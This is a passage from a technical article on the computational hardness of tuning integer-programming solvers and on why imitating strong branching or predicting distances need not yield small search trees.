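In the third program, two "false" values add up to at most 2/7, which is too little, and two "true" values add up to more than 1/2, which is too much. In the last program, three "false" values add up to at most 3/7, while one "true" value brings the sum above 1/2. All trees therefore have one node exactly when the multipliers encode a solution of the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 900 training programs with 200 multipliers. No coefficient exceeds 8 and each program is easy to solve by hand, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding multipliers that suit all of them.

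Finding nearly optimal multipliers is also hard. When the formula has a solution, the smallest possible number of extra nodes is 0, so any method guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best would have to find that solution. Sharma also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bring the average number of extra nodes within a certain additive constant of the best. Every formula that is far from having a solution produces many three-node trees whatever the multipliers are. For such families, a polynomial-time tuner therefore can't guarantee a small γ unless P = NP.

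### Why a small pseudo-dimension doesn't help

For *m* multipliers, the pseudo-dimension of this family lies between *m* and order m · log m. Learning a few thousand multipliers doesn't require an unusual amount of data, so the family is statistically easy to learn. But the pseudo-dimension depends on the logarithm of the number of behaviours, while the time needed to search through them depends on the number itself. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100, or about 10^30, assignments.

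More data doesn't make the search easier. If D picks one of the 900 programs at random, a large sample will contain all of them, and the tuner faces the same formula again.

Another of Sharma's constructions shows that ERM can be easy or NP-hard at the same pseudo-dimension. It is a branch-and-bound solver with an unusual rule for choosing leaves, which looks back at earlier decisions so that the binary digits of one weight control T separate choices. The pseudo-dimension is exactly T whether or not the digits interact. If the digits affect tree size separately on every training instance, ERM is easy because the tuner can set one digit at a time, even though the weight has 2^T different behaviours. ERM becomes NP-hard when pairs of digits interact. Between these extremes, when few digits interact with one another, dynamic programming finds the best weight without listing all the behaviours.

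### Easier cases

The hardness result for cuts applies only when the number of multipliers grows with the problem. If that number is fixed and the coefficients are bounded, the cut changes only at polynomially many hyperplanes, and the tuner can test one point in each region and on each boundary. The polynomial's exponent is the number of multipliers, so this is practical only for very few multipliers. With 18,000 hyperplanes, there are up to about 162 million regions for two multipliers and about a trillion for three.

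If the training set contains only programs that maximise *x* under an upper limit, a computer can solve a system of linear inequalities to check quickly whether one choice of multipliers solves all of them at the root. When no such choice exists, finding the multipliers that solve the most programs is still NP-hard.

Noise in real data can eliminate worst cases that depend on precise values. Sharma studies a second cut-tuning problem, in which a single number controls a batch of separately rounded cuts. Its hard instances have coefficients that grow like 1000^T. If every coefficient changes by a small random percentage, exact tuning takes polynomial time on average, provided the tuner counts only the programs that finish at the root. Random noise in Lasso data similarly reduces the expected number of segments to a polynomial.

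Finding a cut with shared multipliers remains hard even when noise changes each nonzero coefficient independently by up to one part in 40. The proof uses a slightly larger construction that encodes "true" and "false" as intervals whose widths don't shrink as the formula grows, so small errors can't make the two values indistinguishable.

The theorem does not cover a full solver with preprocessing and several rounds of cuts. It also concerns multipliers applied directly to constraints. By contrast, a tuner that mixes four scores for ranking cuts has four weights whatever the size of the program, so the number of regions stays polynomial in the number of candidate cuts. Tuning a few scores therefore has a computational advantage as well as a smaller pseudo-dimension.

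### Imitating a good rule

A network that scores branching variables has too many weights to enumerate their possible values, and the size of the search tree jumps as the weights change, so gradients don't help. Researchers often train the network to predict strong branching scores instead, which is a smoother objective. Strong branching solves the relaxations of both children for every candidate variable and scores the variable by the product of the two drops in the bound. It tends to give small trees but takes a long time, so a network is trained to predict its scores rather than compute them directly.

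Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, prove that accurately predicting strong-branching scores doesn't guarantee small trees. For every n ≥ 3 and every ε > 0, they construct a program with 5n variables and a scoring rule that stays within ε of the strong-branching score for every candidate, at every node of both rules' trees. Strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes, while the constructed rule needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 30, these bounds are 61 and about 2.1 billion nodes.

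The program consists of *n* identical blocks, each with a variable *b* that is worth splitting on and a variable *y* that is not. For n = 30, the relaxation values each block at 245 and the best whole-number solution at 238:

| Split | Block's bound on the two sides |
|---|---|
| on *b* | 238 and 34 |
| on *y* | 242 and 242 |

Splitting on *b* settles the block, because the side with a bound of 34 can be pruned. Splitting on *y* leaves both sides with bounds above 238, so neither can be pruned. After 30 such splits there are 2^30 open nodes, each with a bound of 7,260, while the optimum is 7,140.

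On this program, strong branching gives *b* a score of 1,477 and *y* a score of 9, so only a very poor imitator would choose *y*. Cheng and Basu shrink the objective so that an arbitrarily small error can change the choice. Strong branching replaces any drop below a fixed minimum with that minimum, so once all drops are below it, every candidate has the same score. It breaks the tie by choosing the variable listed first, which is *b*. The imitator adds ε/2 to the score of *y* and so always picks *y*.

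The small tree in this example comes from the order of the variables, since the scores no longer distinguish good splits from bad ones. The theorem shows that close scores don't guarantee trees of similar size, but it doesn't show that a small error can make useful scores useless. Cheng and Basu prove separately that changing only the tie-breaking can have the same exponential effect.

Their result about wrong decisions doesn't depend on ties. On the original program, a policy that differs from strong branching at *k* of its *n* decisions can produce a tree with at least 2^(k+1) · n/7 nodes. For n = 100 and k = 10, the policy agrees with strong branching at 90% of its decisions, and its tree has at least 29,000 nodes instead of 201.

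This 90% covers only the nodes that strong branching visits. The policy's own tree contains 1,023 nodes at which it makes the wrong choice, and most of them never appear in the strong-branching run. Imitation training has the same limitation, because its examples usually come from runs of the expert.

The expert can also be the wrong one to copy. An expert that ranks cuts by how far each one lowers the relaxation's bound can produce a much larger search tree than ranking by efficacy. In a construction with *m* blocks and room for *m* cuts, the expert picks cuts that lower the bound by 1.15 each, while ranking by efficacy picks cuts that lower it by only 0.15 each. For *m* = 180, the expert's cuts lead to more than 6 million nodes, compared with at most 361 for the efficacy cuts. The expert's cuts leave two fractional variables in each block, and strong branching then splits on the less helpful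 one.

### Why the guarantees survive

This is consistent with the guarantees in earlier sections, which use tree size itself as the utility. Cheng and Basu's generalisation theorem covers every setting of the network's weights, including those that imitation training finds. If such a network produces huge trees on average on new instances, it also does so on a large enough training set, so the gap between the two averages is small even though γ is large.

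A learning theorem could also bound the generalisation gap of imitation error, which would guarantee that the network predicts strong-branching scores accurately on new instances. It would not guarantee anything about tree size, because that requires a bound on tree size in terms of imitation error, and the constructions above show that no useful bound of this kind holds in general.

A tuner can check for this failure by measuring tree size on held-out instances. Training on tree size directly, for example with reinforcement learning, removes the mismatch, but it is hard to learn which of many decisions caused a large tree.

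### Heuristics trained to predict distances

Networks for A* and GBFS usually learn to predict the remaining distance to the goal, which is also a stand-in. The following example is similar to Cheng and Basu's, though they don't discuss path-finding. Suppose a direct path of cost C leads from the start to the goal. The start also leads into a binary tree with 20 levels of splits, and every route through the tree costs C + ε/2. With exact distances, A* follows the direct path. If the heuristic is too low by ε inside the tree and exact elsewhere, every vertex in the tree has score C − ε/2, and A* explores all of them, about two million, before it accepts the goal.

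This heuristic never overestimates, so a loss that penalises overestimation does not rule it out. A* still returns a least-cost path, and the only harm is extra search effort. On puzzles where every move has cost 1, errors below one half are harmless except among states on some least-cost path, because any other route is at least one move longer.

Prediction error is an unreliable measure of how well a heuristic guides GBFS, because the search depends only on how the heuristic ranks nodes. Adding 100 to every heuristic value makes the predictions very inaccurate but leaves the search unchanged. Swapping two nearly equal values can send the search down a different path, even though the error hardly changes.

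A surrogate objective is safer when a theorem relates it to the real objective. For example, the sum of a heuristic's inconsistencies along a shortest path bounds how much longer A*'s path can be than the shortest one, but it doesn't bound the number of vertices A* explores.

### How much the worst cases matter

Cheng and Basu describe their results as worst cases that don't conflict with the success of learned policies on structured problems, and note that such policies often beat default rules on the kinds of instance they were trained for. Their constructions need many identical blocks, exact ties or carefully placed thresholds, and ordinary solver features can counter some of them. In one example, loosening a set of cuts by a tiny amount raises the smallest possible tree from one node to 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. But the objective is always a whole number, so a solver that rounds its bound down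 would still finish at the root.

Practical results also support this. Balcan and colleagues report that companies used automatically configured integer-programming methods in auctions worth $60 billion from 2002 to 2010. The 2024 network that chooses cuts and the improved version of COUP, described earlier, also did well in tests against other methods.

These results don't show how close the tuned configurations come to the best one in their family, because the best is known only in small cases, such as a single branching weight, where enumeration can find it. The 2024 network was also trained on tree size, so its success is not evidence that imitation works.

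Cheng and Basu recommend testing a learned policy for fragility on the instances where it will be used. A designer can add small errors to the predicted scores, break ties differently, or override a few decisions, and see how much larger the trees become. They also suggest training losses that account for the margin between the best and second-best candidates. They leave open which classes of instance have enough structure for accurate imitation to guarantee a small tree.
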